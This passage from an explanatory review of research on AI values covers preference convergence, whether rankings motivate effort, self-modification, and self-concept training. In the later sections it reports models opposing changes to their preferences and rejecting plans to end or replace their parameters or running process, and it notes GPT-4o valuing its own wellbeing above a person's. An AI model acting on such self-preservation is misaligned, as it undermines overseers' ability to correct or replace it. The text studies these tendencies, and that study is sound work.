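The researchers treated each model's values as a list of numbers and compared pairs of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites. For example, if one model gives three outcomes values of 2, 1 and −3, and another gives them 1, 2 and −3, the similarity is (2 + 2 + 9) / (√14 × √14) = 13/14, or about 0.93. More capable models had substantially more similar values, including models from different families.

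A hidden connection between intelligence and goals could explain this convergence. But models might also absorb their preferences from human writing, since more capable models generally learn more from largely the same text. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping training data drives the convergence. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different collections of text.

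Some evidence already supports the data explanation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that language models agree almost perfectly in their stated values, much more than people do. General intelligence doesn't produce that much agreement among people, so the models' agreement probably comes from something else they share.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens using profiles from US census data, and trained the model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. If intelligence fixed a model's preferences, retraining should not have changed them without changing its intelligence. This was a single case study, though, so it doesn't show that every preference would be equally easy to change.

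Some of the models' preferences are hard to explain as moral insight. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but their training on human writing, and later as assistants, could explain that too.

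### Do these preferences motivate anything?

Having goals takes more than ranking outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The researchers first repeated the elicitation procedure with seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. The fitted values correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing.

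They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other models then compared pairs of results without knowing which version each came from. The table shows how often the work for the high-ranked outcome won, excluding ties.

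| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since they did much better work when the instructions urged them to. The stated consequences also had some effect, since the models did worse when success would lead to something harmful. But the models' own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they did.

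If a person said she badly wanted to save certain lives but worked no harder for a prize that would save them, we would doubt that saving them was one of her final goals. The same doubt applies to the models, although a model might treat the sponsor's promise as fictional. On Dung's deflationary notion of a goal, the evidence is mixed, because the rankings predict the models' answers to forced choices very well but don't predict how well the models write.

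Other studies raise doubts about the rankings. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the heavy reliance on questions that force a choice between two options. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) finds that minor changes of context can substantially alter the preferences a model expresses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* survived translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, but argues that the setting in which people use a model can still change its preferences. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. It concludes that language models are still some way from being fully coherent agents.

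Some researchers question whether models have values at all. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks whether a model's answers come from a stable core of values or are partly random products of text generation. In one test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet. For more than half of the tweets, the models gave inconsistent answers across five attempts, although they were highly consistent on mathematics. This inconsistency is weak evidence about values, because a person with firm principles might also choose different emojis on different attempts.

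The finding that models become more coherent as they become more capable is better supported. *AI Revealed Preferences* reproduces it with new sets of outcomes, and infers preferences from what models choose to do instead of from what they say. If this trend continues, later models may fit Bostrom's description of an agent with final goals better than current ones. For now, a model's stated values may not be the ones that guide its behaviour, so neither convergence nor disagreement in stated values is strong evidence about final goals.

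### When models rewrite themselves

Two experiments from 2026 come close to the earlier numerical example's test of whether a general system would keep an odd goal. One let models revise their own instructions but didn't give them an odd goal. The other gave models an unusual idea of what they were, then threatened the thing they were meant to see as themselves.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) ran the first experiment 54 times with six models from four companies. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. It could draft new instructions, test them in conversations with a copy of itself, adopt them, and then repeat the process or declare itself finished. In a third of the runs, the model had no assigned goal. In the others, it had to make itself either happier or better, in whatever sense it chose.

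All six models listed honesty, clarity and curiosity among their values in most of their runs, usually from the first draft. No model adopted a value that favoured deception, harm or seeking power. Models added and dropped other values between drafts. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped at least one of four common themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that it had included in an earlier draft.

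Each model also had its own tendencies. Both Claude models always decided that they had finished, and one of them cut its instructions to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let another of its runs continue for 101 rounds, and blind comparisons of 20 of the changes found no reliable difference between the answers before and after. When Gemini-3 Pro tried to become happier, it adopted a series of characters, each of which criticized the one before. The Gardener, for example, replaced the Weaver and objected that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow.

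The models probably had good values before they modified themselves, so this result may not support the idea that reflection leads general minds to good values. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-modification, and each model's final instructions resembled its own initial answers more than any other model's. All six models had also learned from human writing and then been trained as assistants. Häggström's argument predicts this kind of stability, since a model has to judge new instructions by the values it already has.

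The values a model put in writing still depended partly on the aim the experimenter assigned. Instructions written to make the model better nearly always mentioned the user (99%), but only 31% of those written to make it happier did. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, not their parameters, and Stroganov analysed the values mostly from the wording, so the results don't show whether the values guided behaviour. Claude helped write the paper, which Stroganov acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

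Stability alone wouldn't show that a model's self-image is sensible, either. The forum essay *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reached the conclusion in its title by giving models various identities and asking them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to switch to others.

Mazeika and colleagues found some signs that more capable models want to keep their preferences. They asked models to evaluate futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would reverse. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their strong preferences, as Häggström would expect. However, people often object to having their values changed, so the models may have learned this attitude from human writing.

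*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), the second of the 2026 experiments, showed that training can change what a model tries to keep. Hao and Ho taught five open models one of five answers to what "I" refers to. For each answer, they used 1,200 short dialogues that made factual claims about identity, for example that the model is its parameters and ends when they no longer exist, but expressed no preferences or value judgements. They then asked the models whether they approved of plans to end or replace various things, and what they would carry over to a new version of themselves. The table shows the changes from the original models, in percentage points.

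| What the model learned to call "I" | Rise in rejecting a plan to end or replace it | Rise in ranking it first to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | 45 | 74 |
| The running process | 52 | 45 |
| Its family of models | 27 | 55 |
| Its goal | 8 | 46 |
| Its preferences | 24 | 4 |

For the process and the family, the second column uses the model's stored conversations and an archive of its earlier versions, the nearest things a model could carry over. In 14 of the 20 cases where a plan threatened something other than what the model had learned to call "I", the model became less likely to reject the plan after training, so the training didn't make the models more protective in general.

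Models with the same original abilities therefore protected different things after being trained on different descriptions of themselves. This fits the view that intelligence doesn't determine what a model protects. It also suggests that a general model's attachment to its goal might depend on its self-image as well as on the kind of reasoning Häggström describes. In other scenarios, the retrained models tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they controlled its design. All of these choices were made in imagined situations, and a model that says it would reject a plan to replace its goal may not act to stop a real one.
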